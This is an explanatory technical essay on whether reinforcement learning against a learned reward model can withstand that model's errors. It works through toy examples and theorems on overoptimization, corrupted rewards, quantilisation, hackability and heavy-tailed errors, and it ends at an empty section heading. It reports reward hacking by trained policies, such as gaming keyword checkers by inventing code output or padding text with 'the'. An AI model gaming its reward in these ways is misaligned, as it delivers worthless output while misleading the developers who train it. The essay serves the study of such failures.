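# Can reinforcement learning on a learned reward withstand errors in the reward model when no external reward is available?

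## Training on a learned reward: the setting and the question

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Chess and Atari games come with a score, but most work that people would like to hand over does not. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of answering emails and running a business, where the objective exists only in the user's intentions. The usual solution is to train a second model to predict how people would judge a piece of behaviour, and to use its predictions as the score. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second model then has the role that the environment has in ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*.

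Any learned score has errors. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the responses that score highest, and a response can score highest because it is good or because the reward model's score is wrong. The question is how far this training can be trusted when no true score is available to correct it.

The policy is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The true reward R(x, y) is what the designers want maximized, and the learner never observes it. The reward model is a learned function whose score s(x, y) stands in for R. A proxy reward is any score that training maximizes, whether it comes from a reward model, a checking program or the policy itself. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward through behaviour that the true reward does not favour. Overoptimization means that further training raises the proxy reward while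 the true reward falls. To observe this, researchers substitute a trusted score for R, called the gold reward, and keep it hidden from the learner.

### From human comparisons to a score

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that in some domains people could choose the better of two short video clips more easily than they could score either one. For a language model, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a person to pick the better one.

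The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 points to 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset, the loss

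−log σ(s(x, chosen) − s(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the chosen response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the two scores toward the human preference. Lambert writes that in practice, developers add a small layer that outputs a single number to a language model, and usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

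The loss determines only the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal outcome of the later training, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The lack of comparisons for some responses is a more serious problem. Developers usually sample the pairs from the reference policy π₀, which is the policy before reinforcement learning, so the loss averages over what π₀ tends to write. The score for a kind of response that π₀ almost never writes is an extrapolation, and a large error in that score barely affects the average.

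### The penalized objective and its solution

If training simply maximized the score, it would end on the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, however strange. Standard RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from π₀. It maximizes

E[s(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E is an average over the trained policy's own responses, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the same responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that π₀ would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and keeps the responses varied.

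This problem has an exact solution. For each prompt,

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(s(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the right-hand side q. A line of algebra turns the objective for one prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at its largest, zero, exactly when π equals q.

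*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory in the 2000s, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This interpretation also reveals a weakness, which is that the update treats every score as equally reliable, whether thousands of comparisons support it or none do. An error of δ in a response's score multiplies that response's weight by exp(δ/β), so lowering β magnifies the effect of errors.

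Rafailov and colleagues inverted the formula to derive direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is still learned from those comparisons, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO-trained policies also overoptimize.

### How a small average error becomes a large one

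Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.199, B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.001. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 3.

By the usual measures, this is an excellent reward model. Its average error over the reference policy's answers is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003. Given two different answers drawn from the reference policy, it would pick the better one 99.4 percent of the time. Putting the numbers into the closed-form solution gives the following.

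| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected score | Expected true reward | True reward if C had scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.199 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.599 |
| β = 1 | 0.288 | 0.702 | 0.011 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.537 | 0.100 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.907 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Light optimization raises the true reward to a peak of about 0.65, near β = 0.65, because the policy shifts from B to A faster than it shifts to C. As β decreases further, the true reward falls, and at β = 0.25 the policy gives C, the worthless answer, nine times in ten. The expected score rises throughout, so a developer watching only the score would see steady progress. The KL penalty works as designed throughout. At β = 0.25 the policy incurs a penalty of about 1.5 but gains about 2.2 points of score, so the objective is higher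 overall. Experiments with real reward models show a similar rise and fall in true reward.

What the average error misses is coverage: how well the data behind the reward model represent the behaviour that a policy would produce. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it with a coefficient, the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the responses of the policy π. A low value means good coverage. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always answers A has 1/0.199, or about 5, and a policy that always answers C has 1,000. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most

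√(coverage coefficient × mean squared error under π₀)

In the example, the mean squared error under π₀ is 0.001 × 3² = 0.009. The bound is 0.21 for the policy that always answers A. For the policy that always answers C, it is √(1,000 × 0.009) = 3, which equals that policy's actual error. The reward model is therefore accurate enough for the first policy but useless for the second, and training favors whichever policy scores higher.

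The example assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real training moves in steps. Under policy gradient, the standard family of algorithms, an answer's influence on the update is proportional to its current probability. At the start of the three-answer example, ignoring the penalty and treating the answers as unrelated, A has about 33 times as much influence as C, although C scores three times as high. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for a simplified policy with a single prompt. If the proxy and true rewards disagree only on sufficiently improbable outputs, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The probability that the theorem allows for the misjudged outputs shrinks exponentially as training lengthens. Stopping early therefore offers protection by limiting optimization, but it does not correct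 the errors in the reward model.

### Random and exploitable errors

The error on answer C harmed training because it occurred every time. If C had scored 3 half the time and −3 the other half, its average score would have been the correct 0, and training would mostly have averaged out the errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random and systematic errors for rewards of 0 or 1. An error is random if its probability depends at most on whether the response is correct, and not on the prompt or any other feature of the response. It is systematic if its probability also depends on such features, for instance on whether the response contains a certain word.

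Random errors weaken the reward signal but don't reverse it. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of good ones. A good answer then earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, where a perfect checker would give 1 and 0, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report one case in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test with the rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent when trained with correct rewards. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

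A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error in its reward. Gupta and Joshi call a wrongful acceptance exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues deliberately introduced such errors by training models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy stalled below the level reached in training without the error. When the keyword was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few responses at the start of training.

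The harm from reward model errors depends on their direction and origin as well as their number. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that, at equal noise levels, errors tied to the policy's own outputs do much more harm than independent ones, and excess reward does more harm than withheld reward.

A learned reward model's errors are repeatable almost by construction, because the model is fixed between updates and gives the same response the same score every time. Each error persists until the model is updated, even though overratings and underratings may look randomly scattered across a list of responses. Training can therefore reinforce the same overrated response again and again. It remains uncertain in any given case whether the policy will produce that response often enough to learn from it.

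### Where outside information enters

Training systems differ in how and when outside information reaches the reward. In the simplest arrangement, people supply comparisons once, the developer fits a reward model to them, and reinforcement learning runs against that fixed model with no further correction. An AI judge that stays unchanged during training also provides a fixed reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such a reward inherits the judge's blind spots.

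A developer can instead retrain the reward model on new outside labels. Christiano and colleagues did this by running three processes at once: the policy acted and learned from the predicted reward, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all comparisons so far. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, for between 15 minutes and five hours, and the agent learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study. Because the clips showed recent behaviour, when the policy exploited an error in the reward model, people soon saw the result and could prefer a different clip.

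The policy can also produce its own reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides such rewards into measures of the policy's confidence and measures of agreement among its samples. The simplest agreement reward is majority vote, which samples many answers to a question and gives 1 to every sample that matches the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Such a reward favors correct answers only if the policy already tends to produce them. If 60 percent of the samples are correct, training increases that share, but if 40 percent are correct and 50 percent agree on the same wrong answer, training increases the share of the wrong answer. This concentration of probability on the answers that were already most likely is called sharpening.

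An intermediate case is a self-produced reward with occasional outside checks. Gupta and Joshi describe one system in which a formal proof checker vets the majority answer, and another in which researchers obtain correct labels for a fifth of the problems. Most of the reward still comes from the policy, but the outside checks can sometimes override it.

A system with no external reward signal can still have external information. An external reward signal is a score of the policy's behaviour that comes from outside the learned models, such as a game's points, a mark against an answer key or the result of running code. External information is anything from outside that trains or corrects the reward model, including human comparisons, demonstrations and a handful of checked answers. Christiano and colleagues trained agents without an external reward signal, since the agents never saw the game's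 score, but the reward model learned from up to five hours of human judgement. The agents' success is therefore not evidence that a policy can improve without external information, nor is a collapse under majority voting evidence that reward models built on human labels must fail.

Even a policy that rewards itself relies on outside information, since it learned from human text beforehand and somebody chose the questions. The vote itself, however, adds no new information about which answers are right. The term "unsupervised" can also be confusing, because He et al. use it for any reward that needs no human labels. That includes rewards for correctly predicting the next words of an existing text, even though the text supplies facts from outside the model.

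### Three strengths of robustness

The claim that a method "withstands" errors can be weaker or stronger. The weakest useful version is that the trained policy is no worse in true reward than the reference policy, up to some small margin. A developer can guarantee this by not training at all, so it is interesting only for a method that also improves the policy when the reward model is good. A stronger version is that the trained policy comes close to the best policy that the data cover, meaning the best one with a low coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues describe this as the gold standard in the theory of learning from fixed data. It implies that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference policy, which has the lowest possible coefficient. The strongest version is that the trained policy comes close to the best possible policy.

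Adding a fourth answer, D, to the earlier example shows how much the last two claims differ. D has a reference probability of one in a million, and its true reward and its score are both 2. The best possible policy always answers D. But the data contain almost nothing about C or D, so the learner can't tell from them that C's high score is wrong and D's is correct. The best policy that the data cover still answers A, for a true reward of 1. To do better, the learner needs data on the rare answers or a reason to believe that the reward model extrapolates correctly to them.

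The main tool for reaching the best covered policy is pessimism, which means scoring behaviour by a low estimate of its reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains it with a choice among options. The learner uses the data to compute an interval that contains each option's true reward, then picks the option whose interval has the highest lower end. The true reward of the pick is at least the lower end of its own interval, which is at least the lower end of the interval for any other option A. So the loss from not choosing A cannot exceed the distance between A's true reward and the lower end of A's interval. If the data cover A well, that distance is small, however much the reward model overrates options that the data cover poorly. In the three-answer example, an interval for C that reached down to 0 would be enough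 to produce the last column of the table, with a true reward of 0.82 at β = 0.25.

With three answers, one can compute the interval by counting how often each appears in the data, but a large language model has far too many possible responses to count. Huang and colleagues suggest that estimating this uncertainty efficiently may be the greatest barrier to using pessimism with large language models. They also argue that the KL penalty, which many developers use for the same purpose, is too weak a substitute.

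### Tasks that people cannot easily check

Reward model errors are mostly avoidable for a sum or a short program, because an answer key or a test can supply an external reward. They become harder to avoid as tasks move beyond what a person can judge. Leike et al. base their case for reward models on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it, and they propose that AI assistants help people evaluate outcomes where this assumption starts to weaken. He et al. expect reliable ground truth to become increasingly infeasible to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise in specialized fields, and they give this as a motive for rewards that need no human labels.

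Errors in the human labels are also different on such tasks. A tired rater's mistakes are close to random, so they average out with more data. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10 percent chance that the person answers arbitrarily. Raters who cannot follow the substance of an answer are more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Wang and colleagues cite an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as features that reliably win approval. If a confident tone misleads most raters, the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores, and a larger dataset makes it learn this error more precisely.

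## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed

Some impossibility theorems rely on two situations that produce the same observations but call for opposite behaviour, so a learner that does well in one must do badly in the other. For example, when every rater makes the same mistake, the data look just as they would if the raters were right. Other theorems assume a known relation between the proxy and the true reward and address whether optimizing the proxy could still do harm. Nearly all of these results are worst cases over very large classes of rewards, errors or policies, so their practical importance depends on how much of the class a real training run can encounter.

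### Corrupted rewards that look like true ones

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model an agent that moves among a finite set of states. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes C(s, R(s)), where the corruption function C can alter the reward differently in each state. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an optimal agent that knows the true rewards from the start.

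Their no-free-lunch theorem applies when every reward function and every corruption function is possible. For any policy π, including any rule for learning from experience,

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy

The best learning rule can therefore do no more than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward R(s) becomes 1 − R(s) and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. If both readings are correct in one world, then in its mirror image the shower is worth 0, the kitchen is worth 1, and the sensor reverses them. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − p per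 step in the first world and p per step in the second. One of those losses is at least ½, and no policy can lose more than 1 per step.

Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, because if any corruption is possible, the observed reward carries no information about the true one. They therefore add assumptions that make the task much easier: at most q states are corrupt, high true rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even then, a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward, treating the observed reward only as evidence, can do almost as badly as possible. After exploring, it settles in the state that looks best given its beliefs. But some world that meets these assumptions produces the same observations when that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. This requires only two corrupt states. With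 100 states at risk of corruption, the agent's regret tends to 0.99 per step.

This is still a worst case, since it puts the corruption exactly where the agent will end up. But that placement is more plausible under reinforcement learning than it sounds, because training favours behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict an inflated reward. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent can overcome this problem if it can also learn a state's reward from other states. For example, a robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value. Suppose that at most q states corrupt the information the agent receives while in them. If the agent can observe every state's reward either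 from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, it can learn the entire true reward function in a finite expected time. The proof uses a majority vote, since at most q of any 2q + 1 reports about a state are false and the true ones all agree. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough.

Human comparisons of recorded behaviour offer a similar advantage, since the rater watches from outside the situation and a fault in the agent's sensors need not affect the judgement. But the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on what the report is about. If all raters overrate a confident tone, their reports will agree but be wrong. Ten reward models fitted to the same comparisons can all inherit this error, so they are not ten independent reports. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by the human evaluator probably need different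 assumptions.

### Preferences and mistakes

To infer what people want from what they do, an observer needs an account of how they turn wants into actions, including the mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) call this account a planner in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Behaviour reveals only the combined effect of the planner and the preferences, and for any preferences, some planner would produce the observed behaviour.

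If raters choose a confident answer over a hesitant one 80 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores the confident answer about 1.4 points higher, since σ(1.4) is about 0.8. This result depends on the assumption that people tend to choose what they prefer. If they tended to choose what they did not prefer, the same data would put the confident answer 1.4 points lower. If they responded only to tone, we could not tell from the data which answer is better. More comparisons would make the 80 percent figure more precise but would not help us distinguish between the three explanations.

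Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favouring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour is not enough to separate their preferences from their mistakes. Any full explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Adding a few lines to that program gives an explanation in which the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, or one in which they are perfectly irrational and want the opposite. Both explanations are close to the shortest possible, so one that correctly separates preferences from mistakes can be only slightly shorter, and it may be much longer.

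Everitt and colleagues construct a small two-state case in which an agent learns by watching a person act. In one state, the agent always sees the person take the action that suggests a wish to stay there. Either the person prefers that state, or the agent is misreading the action. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so if the agent is misreading the action but considers that less likely, it stays in the wrong state for good.

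Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers learning from behaviour alone, but a learner can also be given assumptions about people's mistakes. Assuming that "people make fewer mistakes when they have the relevant facts and enough time" rules out most of the rival explanations of their behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves conclude that observers need such assumptions. For arithmetic the assumption is uncontroversial, since hardly anyone who approves a wrong sum wants it to be wrong. A particular account of the mistakes is much harder to defend when raters cannot follow the substance of an answer.

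### Choosing at random among good options

A learner without better information can still optimise less aggressively. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the top-scoring part of a trusted distribution instead of taking the highest-scoring option. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits all states, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, and stays there.

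Their bound shows why this helps. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one of them corrupt, and that for any δ at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. With the threshold at 0.968, about 32 states qualify. The agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3 percent of the time and otherwise receives at least 0.968, for an average of at least 0.94. In general, if there are N states in total, the regret per step is at most

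1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

which is about 0.06 here. Under the same assumptions, the Bayesian agent's regret could be close to 1. The randomness matters because the worst case can no longer place the corruption exactly where the agent will go.

For a language model, the reference policy can serve as the trusted distribution. In the three-answer example, A, B and C are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, but C gets the top score. Sampling from the highest-scoring part of the reference distribution then gives these results.

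| Part of the distribution kept | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.199 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| Top 50 percent | 0.398 | 0.600 | 0.002 | 0.698 |
| Top 20 percent | 0.995 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The KL penalty reached only about 0.65 at its best setting. The difference arises because the KL-penalized solution multiplies a response's weight by exp(s/β), so the size of the error matters. Quantilisation uses only the ranking, so its results in the table would be the same if C had scored 300 instead of 3. Keeping the top 20 percent also raises the probability of any response at most fivefold, so the expected amount of any given harm is at most five times that under the reference policy.

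That guarantee holds however wrong the reward model is, but it also limits how often the best responses can appear. An excellent response that the reference policy gives once in a million times appears at most five times in a million. The developer must also choose what share of responses to keep without knowing how common the overrated ones are, and the last row of the table shows what happens when that share is too small. Everitt and colleagues extend quantilisation to tasks where the agent cannot stay in one good state, but they describe that version as impractical because it needs too much data and computation.

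### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

The corrupted-reward theorems concern a learner that does not know how the true and observed rewards relate. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take both reward functions as given and ask whether raising the proxy reward could ever lower the true reward. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward, and unhackable otherwise. An unhackable pair is uninteresting if at least one function is trivial, meaning it gives all policies the same value, or if the two functions are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically.

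Their first theorem is that there are no other unhackable pairs once the set of policies is rich enough. "Rich enough" means that the set contains at least one policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to it. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Its proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum over states and actions,

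J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is how often the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is therefore linear in these visit counts.

With a single prompt and three possible answers, the visit counts are the probabilities of the answers, so each policy is a point in a triangle whose corners are the policies that always answer A, always B and always C. Expected reward is linear, so policies with equal true reward lie on parallel straight lines across the triangle, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two sets of lines have different slopes, then from every point inside the triangle there is a wedge of directions in which the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. If the slopes are the same, the two rewards rank all policies identically or in exactly opposite orders.

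Suppose the true rewards of answers A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. The reward model ranks every two answers correctly, yet the pair of reward functions is hackable. A policy that always answers B has an expected score of 0.6 and an expected true reward of 0.5. A policy that answers A 55 percent of the time and C 45 percent of the time has 0.55 for both. Training that moved the policy from this mixture to B would raise the expected score and lower the expected true reward.

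Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the set of all policies within some small margin of the optimum, so considering only good policies does not help. They also prove it for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. In the triangle, any region with nonzero area contains points with such a wedge around them.

When the policies form a finite list, a proxy reward can differ from the true reward without being hackable. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is truly worth 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must commit to one of the eight possible sets of rooms, this proxy never reverses the true order. (A proxy that rewarded only the attic would, because it would score the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.) If the robot can randomize, however, the original proxy becomes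 hackable. Always cleaning the attic and bedroom has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 2, while cleaning all three rooms half the time and only the attic and kitchen otherwise has a lower average proxy reward, 1.5, but a higher average true reward, 2.5.

The second theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalizes the finite case, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Under this condition, for any true reward and any finite set of policies, there is a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward and that forms an unhackable pair with it. Tilting the lines of equal reward until two policies that used to differ first become tied produces such a proxy, because at that point it has lost a distinction but has not reversed one. The condition is necessary because if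 all the visit counts lay on one line, all the policies would become tied at once and the proxy would be trivial. The theorem offers little reassurance about reinforcement learning on a language model, which adjusts probabilities in small steps and can move through a whole region of policies rather than a finite set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the first theorem to errors in a world model, a learned model of how the environment responds to actions. Agents that train or plan inside such a model can go wrong even if the reward function is perfect. The original proof does not carry over because a policy's value is not linear in the world model's probabilities. The new proof compares the directions in which small policy changes raise the value in the world model and the value in the real environment. Either some change raises one value and lowers the other, or the two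 directions agree everywhere and the rankings are identical. So on any rich enough set of policies, every non-trivial world model that does not rank the policies exactly right reverses the order of some pair. The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues is a special case of this result. Their second theorem does not extend to world models, because for some tasks and finite sets of policies no interesting safe pair of world models exists.

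### How much a reversal costs

A proxy reward can count as hackable even when optimizing it can do little harm. In the example where B scored 0.6 rather than 0.5, a policy change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward by more than 0.1. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for a different reason, which is that it counts policies that training would never find. A dishwashing robot is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change, so a dishwashing reward does no harm by ranking that solution too low. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy does not have to lead to hacking.

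The 2026 paper shows what a graded version can offer. It counts a reversal only if both models rank the two policies in opposite orders by more than a margin ε. Let δ be the largest error in the world model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance, and let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is at most

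H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a margin of 1, the horizon can be up to 11 steps if the error is 0.01 and up to 101 steps if the error is 0.0001. A roughly tenfold longer horizon thus requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

Limiting the error in a proxy reward similarly limits the harm from optimizing it. If the expected score is within η of the true reward for every policy that training might reach, raising the score can lower the true reward by at most 2η. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming such a limit but rejected it because all their motivating examples violate it. For example, the robot in the shower observes the maximum reward where the true reward is small. A small average error on the reference policy's responses does not provide this guarantee, as the three-answer example showed. Later results obtain useful limits by adding assumptions about coverage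 or by keeping the policy near its starting point.

### Heavy and light tails

The KL penalty is the usual way to keep a policy near its starting point, the reference policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that its protection depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The paper treats the score as the true reward plus an error, which has some distribution over the reference policy's responses. This distribution is light-tailed if the probability of an error above x eventually falls at least as fast as some decaying exponential function of x, as in a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every such exponential, as with stock market returns.

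Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and an unbounded true reward are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can make the average true reward arbitrarily large. For example, if both follow a standard normal distribution across the reference policy's responses, the KL-penalized solution raises the average of each from 0 to 1/β. With β = 0.5, the score rises by 4 points, 2 of them real, at a KL divergence of 4. If the error had three times the standard deviation, only a tenth of the gain in score would be real, but the average true reward would still increase without limit as β falls.

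Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x ≥ 1. The average error is then 2, and errors above 1,000 occur once in a million responses. These errors average 2,000, so a policy that produces them once in a hundred responses raises the average error by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Another policy produces errors above one million once in 100,000 responses. This also raises the average error by about 20, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015. If the error is independent of the true reward, neither policy improves the true reward.

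Continuing in this way brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the gain in score can be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score with a finite average, and call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalized objective has no maximum in this case, because the normalizing factor Z(x) in its closed-form solution is infinite for every β.

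To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They used one, built on Pythia 1.4B, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts that Starling overrates. Producing the best of these texts 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13, so exploiting it would not have been worthwhile. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, so it cannot rule out rarer, more extreme scores.

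But light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on the true reward. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except on mediocre responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1. Its errors on these are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, so the average error is zero at every level of true reward. If a developer keeps only responses that score above a very high threshold, nearly all of them will be mediocre responses with large errors, and the average true reward never exceeds 1. In the three-answer example, the errors were bounded and the policy still ended up giving the worthless answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails.

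They also produced the heavy-tailed failure deliberately. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and trained Pythia 1B on a proxy, which was that score plus an error that grew steeply with the number of times the word "the" appeared. The training algorithm adjusted the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. At first the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than usual, but later its responses consisted largely of that word and the proxy reward passed one billion.

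Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that developers can prevent the catastrophic case by capping the score, because a bounded score has no heavy tail. However, capping introduces an error of its own where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no reason to avoid enormous losses. They also note that their theorem proves only that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may well not find them. Still, the theorem undermines the idea that a small KL divergence is itself evidence of safety. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

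### How many times the true reward can turn

In the three-answer example, the true reward rose to a single peak and then fell. If it always did so, a developer who saw it start to fall would know that further optimization could not help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove a similar result for methods such as best-of-n, which samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. The theorem is that as n grows, the expected true reward has at most one turning point. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

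The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Let u be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. Suppose the true reward is 1 when u is between 0.5 and 0.8 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-n then rises from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, falls to 0.18 at n = 15, and rises again to 0.63 at n = 100. The published proof applies a standard theorem about sign changes to a function that changes with n, which the standard theorem does not allow.

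The conclusion does hold under an extra condition: the average true reward r(u) of responses at rank u must itself turn at most once as u increases. The slope of the expected true reward with respect to n is

∫ r′(u) · uⁿ · (−ln u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Suppose r rises until u = c and falls afterwards. Dividing the integral by cⁿ keeps its sign and gives each rank the weight (u/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this weight shrinks at ranks below c, where r′ is positive, and grows at ranks above c, where r′ is negative. So once the integral becomes negative, it stays negative. The same condition guarantees at most one turning point for the KL-penalized solution as β falls. The three-answer example satisfies this condition, because the true reward goes from 0.5 to 1 and then to 0 as the score increases.

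The condition is plausible for a reward model that is informative over most of its range and overrates one kind of response at the highest scores. It can fail if different kinds of overrated responses appear at different score levels, in which case a fall in true reward may be temporary.

Even a guarantee that there is a single peak is not enough to locate it. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the best n, but it needs a sample of responses with true scores, or with scores from a judge trusted as a substitute. Without such a sample, a developer cannot tell which side of the peak the policy is on, because the proxy reward rises on both sides.

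## Theorems that guarantee improvement near the starting policy

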